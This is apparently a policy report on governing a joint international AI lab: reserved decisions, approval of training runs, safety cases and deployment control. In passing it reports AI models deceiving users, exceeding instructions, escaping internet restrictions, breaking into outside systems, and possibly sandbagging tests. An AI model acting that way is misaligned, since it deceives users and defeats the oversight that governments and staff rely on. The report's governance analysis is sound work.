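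Some proposals hardly address which decisions should need government approval. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that a single institution should have a worldwide monopoly on training models above a threshold, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. They explain how governments would stop everyone else from training such models, but not who would make which decisions inside the institution. Its research could move on to powerful general-purpose systems once its existing ones were "deemed to be sufficiently safe", but they don't name a body that would make that judgement. *Taking control* (2023), which supports the same proposal, gives the judgement to "world leaders and AI experts" together, but leaves open what happens if the leaders and the experts disagree.

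Governments could also leave it to companies to build advanced AI and let people and states all over the world buy shares in them. Each company would choose its own products and customers. The host government could block a dangerous product by law, while other governments could only vote any shares they held and regulate sales in their own countries. No list of reserved matters would be needed, because governments would act more as regulators than as owners. But the example lab's two worried governments would have little say over a training run unless one of them was the host.

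### Five questions for sorting decisions

Legislatures have long faced the same problem with agencies that know more than they do and may want different things. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law, which has rules on when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures keep the agency acting as the legislature intended. Five questions can help governments decide what to delegate to a joint lab's management.

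*Can the governments undo the decision later?* If they can, prior approval saves them only from the harm that happens before they next meet.

A decision should need government approval if it shifts power or risk between members. Being fair does not give a director the authority to put one country's networks at risk for another country's benefit.

The case for government approval is stronger when a decision depends more on values than on facts. The director's better knowledge of the facts doesn't help decide how much danger is worth accepting for a new medicine. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 report by the American National Research Council, mainly about hazardous chemicals, that separates risk assessment, which describes a danger as accurately as possible, from risk management, which weighs the danger against what would be lost by avoiding it. On this view, the lab's staff should assess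 the risks, and the governments should at least set the terms for managing them.

*How often does it arise?* and *What does a week's delay cost?* These two questions measure the price of involving the governments.

A rough formula connects the questions. Let p be the chance that a review by the governments prevents a serious mistake, and H the harm from such a mistake that they could not undo later. If the review takes w weeks and each week of delay costs c, prior approval is worthwhile when

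p × H > w × c.

Publishing a model's weights passes easily. With the council's average wait of 45 days, w is 6.4 weeks. If each week costs $10 million, the delay costs $64 million. A review that prevents a harmful release once in a hundred times is then worth having if a harmful release would do more than $6.4 billion of lasting damage, as a model that helped criminals shut down hospitals and power networks might. Suppose instead that the decision is to hire a team leader, and that each week without one costs $50,000. At the same one in a hundred, a bad appointment would have to do $32 million of damage before the director could dismiss the person. (All of these figures are invented, and p is the hardest of them to estimate.)

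Frequency cancels out of the formula, because doubling how often a decision arises doubles both the benefit and the burden of reviewing it. Frequency still matters, though, because the governments' attention is limited. A council that sits for 60 hours a year can give three hours each to 20 decisions, or twelve minutes each to 300. In twelve minutes the delegates will rarely catch a mistake that the staff missed, so p falls towards zero while the delay stays the same.

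### The test applied to ten decisions

The next table applies the questions to the example lab. The frequencies are guesses.

| Decision | Can governments undo it? | Shifts power or risk between members? | Values more than facts? | Times a year | Cost of a week's delay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a team leader | Yes | No | No | 50 | Small | Director |
| Moving processors between research projects | Yes | Rarely | No | 200 | Moderate | Director |
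| Signing a $600 million computing contract | Partly | Yes, if it decides which country hosts the machines | Partly | 5 | Moderate | Council |
| Setting the limit on acceptable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Small | Council |
| Setting rules for the model's behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | Small | Answers conflict |
| Starting a large training run | Partly | Yes | Partly | 3 | Large | Answers conflict |
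| Using a new model inside the lab | Each step, yes | Possibly | No | 15 | Large | Answers conflict |
| Selling access to a model | Mostly | Yes | Partly | 5 | Large | Answers conflict |
| Admitting a new member | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Less than 1 | Small | Council |
| Publishing weights | No | Yes | Partly | 1 | Moderate | Council |

Nearly every criterion favors leaving hiring and moving processors to the director. It is almost as clear that the council should decide whether to admit a member or publish model weights, since both decisions are rare and hard to reverse.

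The governments can set the limit on acceptable risk, because it is mostly a question of values and comes up only once a year, so their involvement wouldn't slow anything down. The limit is also easy to change later, which would normally be a reason to leave it to the director, but these considerations matter more here. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants governments and the public to have a say in such limits, for example on whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of ability.

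A council can vote for a number like that, but the staff will find it very hard to show that a model meets it. To be 95 percent sure from tests alone that a failure happens less than once in a million tries, they would need about three million independent tests without a failure. They will have to rely on judgement instead, and their values will affect the assessment, because a cautious expert and a bold one will interpret the same limited evidence differently. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a separate team whose only job is to estimate the risk. That would remove one motive for a low estimate, but it wouldn't produce better evidence.

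Governments have a reason to approve the rules for the model's behaviour (its constitution), because some of them involve values, such as whether the model may criticize a member government. But the full rules may run to many pages, and staff will want to revise them whenever a test shows that a model has misunderstood one. Forethought would require government approval only for the limits on the constitution, such as a ban on loyalty to any single country or person. The staff could write the rest and show it to the governments afterwards.

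Whether a large training run should need government approval is harder to decide. The director can pause a run, and whether the method will work is a technical question, but the finished model may put the governments' networks at risk. A 45-day wait for approval would cost at most $216 million, the same as a halt of that length. At that cost, if approval has a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a mistake, the wait is worthwhile only if the mistake would cost more than $21.6 billion. If a committee decides within five days, that threshold falls to $2.4 billion. Whether to require approval therefore depends on which body would give it, as well as on the decision itself. The governments could also set conditions in advance and let the director start any run that meets them.

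The governments should apply the test to the lab's internal use of a model as a whole, rather than to each step. Each step alone looks like a decision for management, since the staff can reverse it the next day. But after a year of such use, the staff may no longer be able to work without the model or know everything it has put into the lab's code, and the governments probably couldn't undo all the steps together. Hastings-Woodhouse comes close to judging the use as a whole by having the board approve kinds of research use, which the staff can then continue without asking again.

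The case for government approval is also mixed when the lab sells access. The lab can switch the service off, which is a reason to let the director decide, but the choice of customers determines which countries benefit, which is a reason to involve governments. If access brings in $5 billion a year, the lab loses about $96 million in revenue for each week the service isn't running.

People can answer the test's questions to suit themselves. The example lab's director would call the training run a technical matter, while the two worried governments would call it a matter of national security. The founders would do better to answer the questions while drafting the agreement, before anyone knows whom each answer will favor.

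### Splitting a decision or giving it another name

A list of decisions that need approval binds the director only if she can't avoid it by describing a decision differently. Suppose the council must approve any training run larger than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The staff train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, save the weights, and continue training from them in two more runs of the same size. None of the three runs needs approval, but together they use 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This can happen without dishonesty, because training in stages is often good engineering.

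The agreement can count all the computing that went into a model, including any earlier model it started from. But better methods still weaken a limit on computing, just as they weaken a limit on spending. "Effective compute" corrects for this by adding the gains from better methods to the raw total. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time a model's effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A hundredfold increase would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. A council could use the same kind of trigger for its own approvals. But the staff estimate how much their own methods have improved, so somebody outside management should check the estimate.

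An even simpler way to avoid needing approval is to rename things. The lab could call ten thousand outside users "testers", a ministry's copy of the weights a "backup" and a new model an "update". The drafters can prevent much of this by defining each item by what happens. For example, the rules could require the council's consent whenever anyone who isn't an employee can send requests to a model, whatever the lab calls that person.

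A rule that uses words such as "significant" gives the most power to whoever interprets them. Petropoulos and colleagues address this by having a board of independent experts, outside the executive director's authority, propose the scaling and dissemination decisions that go to the political board. The experts would also audit whether staff follow the safety framework. Management then no longer determines which decisions are significant, as long as the experts hear about the ones it considers insignificant.

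*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that AI labs publish a map of their governance and a register of decisions, because these would reveal their governance to competitors but not their capabilities. At the example lab, the staff could record every decision that nearly required government consent, who made it, and why it didn't need consent. Suppose the register gains 200 entries a year and auditors examine 40 of them at random. If five entries are mislabelled, the auditors have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one is mislabelled, the chance is 20 percent. An audit of this size will therefore probably detect repeated evasion, but it will usually miss a single instance, even a major one.

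The governments depend on staff who know what happened to tell them about decisions that should have gone to the council. The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for employees who disagree with a technical decision. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case, and a surrogate can speak for the employee to keep their name secret. A lab could offer the same procedure to anyone who thinks the council should have been given a decision to make.

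A person should decide what to leave off the list of decisions that need consent, though an AI model could reasonably flag entries for the auditors. The staff may want a model to do the sorting because it could read every entry. But Caputo warns that people may be unable to understand an AI's decisions or tell whether it is serving their interests. This concern is especially serious when a model sorts decisions about its own successor.

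Encryption could make one item on the list nearly impossible to evade. Forethought suggests encrypting a model's weights and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree (six out of nine, for example). If technically feasible, this would protect stored copies well. But the lab has to decrypt a model to use it, so the governments must either approve ordinary work or trust the staff with a working copy.

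### Keeping governments from stretching the list

Governments can also abuse a list without amending the treaty. They can read an item broadly, as the partners in Urenco could with "appropriate measures", or attach so many conditions to an approval that they end up managing the project. Petropoulos and colleagues mention the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council as bodies that have suffered from political interference. Brundage warns that a country with a secret AI project could deliberately use its votes to slow the joint project while its own caught up.

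The council's work grows quickly even when each government has a sensible reason for the item it adds. If each of the nine governments adds one item that comes up five times a year, the council has 45 more votes a year, or about eleven at every meeting.

One way to keep governments from reserving more and more decisions is to limit how many the council can vote on each year. The example lab's agreement could allow 20 a year besides the budget, so that the governments would have to delegate an existing decision before adding another. The number would be arbitrary, and in a busy year it might keep the council from making an important decision, so irreversible acts, such as publishing weights, should not count towards the limit.

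The founders can also agree beforehand on what would justify new controls. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a "Responsible Governance Plan" with triggers of this kind. When models reach a defined level of ability, the plan brings in checks that the board has already approved. The governments then can't invent a reason on the day, and the director can't call the new check interference. The triggers would mostly add controls, but a lab could write some that remove them, for instance after the council has approved ten similar runs without changing anything. (Ten easy approvals might also mean that the director has learned what to propose, so the governments should look at the evidence before they let go.)

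A third approach is for governments to make rules and settle disputes but leave individual cases to others. The NRC works roughly this way. Its five commissioners set binding policy on reactor safety, separate licensing boards usually handle the licence for a particular plant, and the commission makes the final decision on appeals. A lab's council could similarly set the conditions for internal use, let a committee apply them, and hear a case only when the committee and the director disagree.

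Governments may also let a decision take effect first and object later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for restricting AI development, lets a technical body act quickly. Any member of the executive council can veto the body's actions, and its changes lapse after a time unless the council has approved them. This avoids the wait for approval, but giving every member a veto would obstruct a lab as much as a unanimity rule. A lab should require several governments to object before a decision is overturned, and should use this method only for reversible decisions.

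Broad wording makes it harder for the director to avoid government approval by relabeling a decision, but easier for the governments to claim decisions as theirs. Some cases will be unclear however carefully the founders write the rules, so they should also name someone to settle whether a decision needs government approval. Brundage suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people who have no stake in the result. That might suit a question such as the limit on risk, but deciding whether a run counts as an "update" requires people who know the subject.

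The example lab could have a panel of three. The council and the director would each choose one member, and both would have to accept the chair. The panel would have three days to rule on whether a decision needed the council's consent. Meanwhile, the lab could go ahead with anything that wasn't irreversible. The director could then start her training run next week, and if the panel ruled that the run needed consent, the lab would have spent at most $14.4 million on processors before pausing it to wait for the council's decision.

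## How approval of large training runs would work

If the panel rules that the director's run needs the governments' consent, the founding agreement must specify what the governments vote on and when. They could vote on each run above a certain size, or once a year on a plan for all the lab's runs. They could vote several times on the same model as training proceeds, or only when a test shows that a model has an ability listed in the agreement.

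### Four designs

A size limit is the easiest rule to write. It works like the ceiling in the model of delegation, except that the director may ask to exceed it. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, her planned run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to wait for the council's approval, but with a limit of 10²⁷ she could start it next week. The two worried governments can't tell from a run's size whether the model will be good at hacking.

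Under a yearly plan, the director lists the size, aim and safeguards of each large run she expects to make, and the governments vote on the whole list at one meeting. Listed runs can then start without further delay. But a plan approved in January may cover a November run that uses untested methods. The director also has a reason to list more runs than she needs, since adding one later requires another vote. The council could attach conditions to each entry, such as that approval lapses if the trial models do better than expected on hacking tests.

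For checkpoints within the making of one model, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four possibilities:

- before pre-training, once the staff have settled the plan for the run
- after pre-training, before post-training begins
- before anyone uses the model inside the project, with the option of approving some uses and not others
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, the technical staff present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The project's expert board must approve it by a supermajority. If the staff can't make the case, the model doesn't move to the next step.

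OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a version of the fourth design for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before their models passed each set level of capability. The first level would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the levels and what part governments might play.

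With a capability trigger, most models don't need a vote. But staff can't test a model before it is trained, so the governments must either vote after training or rely on forecasts from smaller models. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that staff report an ability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop, which would give the board some warning.

The table compares the designs for the example lab, assuming the lab trains three large models a year and one of them departs from the yearly plan or shows a listed ability.

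| What the governments approve | Votes a year | Average wait per model, council | Average wait per model, five-day committee | Evidence at the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each run above a size limit | 3 | 45 days | 5 days | Trial models |
| A yearly plan | 2 | 15 days | under 2 days | Trial models at best, often only intentions |
| Four checkpoints | 12 | 180 days | 20 days | Trial models at first, then the model itself |
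| Models with a listed ability | 1 | 15 days | under 2 days | Test results |

Four checkpoints give the governments the best evidence, but the 180-day wait is twice as long as the training run. Careful timing would help a little, because a 90-day run that starts just after one council meeting ends around the next, so the second vote might involve no wait. However, the papers for that meeting, sent out two weeks earlier, would lack the final results. Post-training and internal use don't fit the council's schedule in this way. Checkpoints are therefore practical only if a committee or a resident board can vote on them.

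### FLOP, cost, effective compute and capability

Lawmakers have mostly chosen FLOP because a developer can calculate it before a run starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its scope from both laws. The example lab's run on 100,000 processors would pass the European threshold on its third day and the Californian one after about a month.

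Neither law requires a developer to get permission to train, but crossing the threshold brings duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Legislators can set the threshold fairly low because including a harmless model only means some paperwork for its developer, whereas at the example lab it would delay the training run by 45 days.

The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in Forethought's draft treaty applies only to models that member countries train outside the joint project. Members would need permission to exceed it, and would have to accept checks that they weren't giving such a model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Founders who copied the figure into their own lab's list of reserved matters would be applying it to a joint project's own runs, which the treaty's limit doesn't cover.

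A FLOP limit does not account for improvements in training methods. Staff can also get around it by distillation, training a small model on a large model's answers to reproduce much of its skill with far fewer operations.

A dollar limit is easier for finance ministries to understand, but it allows larger runs whenever processors get cheaper. The lab may also be able to assign almost any cost to a run if members contribute machines instead of cash.

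Effective compute corrects the main fault of FLOP but depends on an estimate. Suppose the staff think their methods improve by a factor of between 1.5 and 3 a year. After two years, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would count as between 6.75 × 10²⁶ and 2.7 × 10²⁷. With a limit of 10²⁷, the director could avoid a vote by choosing an estimate near the low end.

Of these measures, capability is the closest to what the governments fear and the hardest to assess well. Testers may not think of the right task, or may not try hard enough to get the model to do it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may also recognize a test and deliberately do badly.

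OpenAI wants to base its levels on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of eight means the next fragment of text is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

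A joint lab could avoid the problems of comparison and verification. It would mainly compare its own models with each other, and the council's advisers could keep the test text and measure perplexity themselves. But a model could still become much better at hacking while its perplexity hardly changed.

No single measure is good enough, but each has different weaknesses. Hastings-Woodhouse would require staff to report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The example lab could require approval after either of the last two events. Staff who distilled a model to stay under the computing limit would then still need a vote if the model passed the hacking test.

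### What counts as one run

Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. These runs can be large and risky enough to need separate approval. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

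One pre-trained model can also be the base for many others. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model had deceived users and exceeded its instructions. The company still hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning and for later models, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If a council had approved "the run" that produced the base model, its members could reasonably disagree about whether that approval covered the models built from it.

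California's law counts the compute used for later reinforcement learning toward a model's total. That stops staff from splitting a run to avoid a limit, but it could also make governments vote on small runs. Suppose the limit is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a base model has used 2.9 × 10²⁶, and each further run of reinforcement learning uses 4 × 10²⁴. The third of these takes the total over the limit, and from then on the governments have to vote on every run, however small. The agreement could instead require a new vote only when the total has grown by half since the last one. The staff could then make 36 such runs without a vote, and the governments would depend on the capability tests to detect whether any of them had made the model dangerous.

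Computing used after training is harder still to count. A model often does better if it can reason for longer, and the lab can run thousands of copies at once. If the example lab ran its 100,000 processors this way for another 90 days, they would perform another 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a limit on training would not count any of it. But some of those copies might be producing exercises to train the next model. Reinforcement learning also mixes training with use, because the model has to produce the attempts that the computer scores. The founders could count any computing that produces training data as training, and cover the rest with rules on internal use.

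### How a fixed limit ages

Suppose the largest routine runs grow fivefold a year and the founders set the limit at ten times the size of such a run. Routine runs reach the limit after t years, where 5ᵗ = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

After that, the council has to vote on runs that the staff consider ordinary. The number of votes also keeps growing. If the lab makes ten times as many runs at a tenth of the size, a limit that catches three runs a year in month 17 will catch 30 a year in month 34. (On a flat budget the example lab couldn't grow this fast for long, because after about 14 months a single run would need all its processors.)

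The founders could index the limit so that it rises automatically. If it is multiplied by i every year, routine runs reach it after

t = ln 10 / ln (5 / i) years.

| Limit multiplied each year by | Routine runs reach it after | Limit after three years, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | one eighth |
| 1 (fixed) | 17 months | the same |
| 2 | 30 months | 8 times |
| 3 | 54 months | 27 times |
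| 5 | never | 125 times |

If the limit rises as fast as training runs grow, the council's workload stays steady, but after three years the lab could make a run up to 125 times the original limit without approval. If methods also became twice as efficient every year, that run would be worth 1,000 times the original limit in effective compute. The limit would still pick out unusual runs, but it would no longer be related to how dangerous a model might be. Halving the limit every year would keep the ability of models trained at the limit roughly constant, but routine runs would reach that limit in twelve months.

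If the limit is indexed to the lab's own runs, the staff can raise it by training larger models. If it is indexed to the largest runs anywhere, the lab can keep up with its competitors, but the least cautious company then influences when the nine governments get a vote. Forethought would let its organization change the 10²⁷ limit as it learns more about what models can do. For the example lab, a fixed limit that the council must reset each year, when it votes on the budget, seems better than either index. This would take one vote a year, and the governments would have to decide openly how much more to allow.

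### How much changes in 45 days

AI may improve noticeably during the average 45-day wait for the council to meet. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that, on METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI models complete 80 percent of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months. If the length doubles every four months, the tasks that the best models can complete would be about 29 percent longer when the council meets than when the director asked for approval.

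The doubling time is quite uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, so 45 days could be anything from 23 to 51 percent of the doubling time. METR has since corrected some recent values downwards by up to 20 percent, and its tasks are now too short to measure the strongest models reliably. Also, a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful or dangerous.

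AI companies have recently accepted delays to training. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom reports that Anthropic put off pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incidents. That delay of 42 days is almost exactly the council's average wait. So a leading company thought it could manage with such a delay once, but this is weaker evidence that a lab could manage with one before every large run.

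The director can also ask earlier. If she sends her request two months before the processors are free, none of them will sit idle while the governments deliberate. But the governments will be voting on older trial results, and she may have to ask again if later results change the plan.

### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as concerning a system's deployment in a given context. Before pre-training there is no system to deploy, so a safety case at that stage has to rest on trial models and on the lab's means of containing whatever it produces. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable. In a joint lab, the council's limit on acceptable risk would determine what level of risk is unacceptable.

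On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published its first guidelines on the subject, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They state that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They would therefore not apply to the pre-training run that the example lab's director wants to start.

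The review procedure is surprisingly demanding for a company. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report looking for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If three reviewers each independently approve 95 percent of runs, they would stop about one run in seven (1 − 0.95³). Under the same assumptions, nine governments that need six votes to approve a run would stop fewer than one in a thousand.

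However, the reviewers at OpenAI work for the company that wants the run, and they probably agree with each other more than this calculation assumes. A joint lab could have the council's own advisers write the dissenting report and send it to the governments with the safety case. That would give delegates who can't judge the technical argument themselves at least two opinions to compare.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slow its releases. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how strong a safety case must be for reviewers to accept it.

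Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that requires one will probably have to pause. The example lab's founders should decide in advance whether they would accept a pause. If the agreement requires a full safety case, the two worried governments may not need to win a vote to stop a training run, because the staff won't be able to write one. If it requires only the best argument available, the director will nearly always have something to submit, and the governments will have to judge whether it is good enough.

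## Is deployment a political or a managerial decision?

Suppose the staff's safety case is good enough, the example lab trains its model, and the tests find nothing alarming. The director wants to sell access to the model, but the two worried governments want the council to decide who may use it and for what. Most of the published plans are closer to the governments' position, at least for significant deployments, while the way AI companies work is closer to what the director wants.

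### Who decides on releases now

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to deploy a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users and exceeded its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). According to OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review such judgements, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Fifty days after announcing the decision, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

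A developer doesn't need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can intervene afterwards. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could also withdraw or recall a model (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

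The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the wider enforcement effort.

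The American government has gone further without formal power to do so. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request followed an executive order asking certain companies to submit new models for review voluntarily.

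### The political case

The case for having governments decide on deployment has three premises: deployment creates risks and benefits for people who did not choose them, some of its effects can't be undone, and only governments are accountable to the people affected.

People bear risks they did not choose. A hospital can lose its records to criminals who use a model that nobody at the hospital has heard of. But models can also harm strangers before release, as OpenAI's experimental agents did when they broke into Hugging Face and Medicare, so unchosen risk supports government control of internal use as much as of release. Cars also impose this kind of risk when they kill pedestrians, and governments control it with general standards instead of voting on each new car.

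Some effects of deployment can't be undone. The clearest case is when the lab publishes the weights, because even a recall order from the Commission wouldn't retrieve the copies. Selling access is easier to reverse, though cutting off a customer doesn't take back software the customer has already written.

The claim that only governments answer to the people affected is the weakest of the three. Nine governments answer to their own voters, but a model sold worldwide also affects people in other countries. Forethought's proposal would partly make up for this. Countries that stayed out of the project but kept to its limits on training would be promised a share of the profits and a commitment not to use AI against their sovereignty, though they would still have no vote on deployment. Companies also answer to courts. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he called a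 "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a joint lab with legal immunity might never face one.

These objections don't refute the more modest claim that governments represent the affected people better than a director does. That is a reason for the council to control deployment, but it doesn't show that the council must vote on each release, since ministers can also answer to voters for the rules they set.

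### The managerial case

The director would reply that releases are frequent, staged and technical, and that politicians would decide them late or for national advantage.

OpenAI released five models in about 75 days in late 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two smaller models later that month, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The two GPT-6.2 models followed in November. A council that meets every 90 days would have met at most once in that time. But few of the five models raised a new question. In August, OpenAI had paused some of its work because of GPT-6 Astra's likely hacking skill. GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first public model rated "high" for speeding up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A rule that required a vote only when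 a model reached a new level of danger might have led to two votes, one on each of these models.

Staged release reduces the risk, since the lab can start with a few customers and widen access if nothing goes wrong. But rare problems may not appear until the later stages. If one user in 10,000 finds a way to make the model do something dangerous, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of including one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), while a trial with 100,000 users will almost certainly include one. Stages also give governments convenient points at which to decide, as the GPT-5.6 case suggests.

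A release is only partly a technical matter. Staff can measure how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions, but they can't determine by measurement how often is too often, which is presumably why Jain spoke of a trade-off.

The worry about national advantage is reasonable, since a government that approved customers one at a time could easily favour its own companies. But managers have interests too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public. There is no sign that this affected the safety review, but the director of a lab with competitors would feel similar pressure.

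### Governments set the standard, management certifies

In a middle position, governments set the acceptable risk and the permitted uses, and management certifies that a model stays within them. A certified model can then go on sale without a vote. Petropoulos and colleagues propose something close to this, a safety framework whose deployment standards tighten as models pass set levels of ability.

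One advantage is that the certifier can't change the standard. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company had good reason to, since much of the document dated from 2023, and it said it was tightening its safeguards. But a company that writes its own standard could as easily loosen it, so a joint lab's director should have to ask the council for any change.

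Certification can't be free of value judgements when the evidence is weak. Suppose the governments rule that a model must not significantly help criminals attack power networks, and the evaluators think there is a chance p that it would. If the release is worth B when the model meets the rule and does net harm H when it doesn't, releasing it is worthwhile when (1 − p)B is greater than pH, or

p < B / (B + H).

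With B at $1 billion and H at $20 billion, the limit is 4.8 percent. With H at $4 billion, it is 20 percent. Evaluators who put the chance at 10 percent should refuse the model in the first case and certify it in the second, on exactly the same test results. (All these figures are invented.)

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses, since they can report the probability and leave the decision to others. In a joint lab, the council could set the limit at 5 percent beforehand, and the evaluators would report their 10 percent without weighing power cuts against revenue.

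Jeffrey's reply works well when competent people arrive at similar probabilities. With a new kind of model, one team might say 3 percent and another 15, and an official choosing between them will be influenced by how cautious she is. The governments can settle some of this in advance too, for example by ruling that the higher estimate counts. They can't settle which tests the teams should have run, so the evaluators will still have to use some judgement.

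A vague standard makes this worse. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Some of Microsoft's payments and rights depended on the verdict, although people disagree about what AGI means. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports the end of the AGI clause. After only six months, the companies had replaced the experts' verdict with a fixed date. Under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves. Forethought's draft treaty includes a similar expert committee. If the committee found that AGI had arrived, a five-year deadline for permanent arrangements would begin,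 but the treaty also sets 2045 as the final date if that year comes first.

### How the European Union approves medicines

The EU has divided decisions about medicines in this way for decades. A company that wants to sell certain kinds of new medicine, including most new cancer drugs, applies to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's scientific committee, which has a member from each EU country, judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Under the regulation of 2004, the committee has 210 days to give an opinion, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission then has 67 days to consult a committee of the member governments and make the legal decision.

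The two limits add up to 277 days, in which OpenAI, at its autumn pace, would release about 18 models. But the political step takes less than a quarter of that time, so most of the delay comes from the scientists. The political step can also be much shorter, as when the Commission authorized the first Covid vaccine on 21 December 2020, the same day the committee recommended it. A reform the Commission proposed in 2023 would reduce the two limits to 180 and 46 days.

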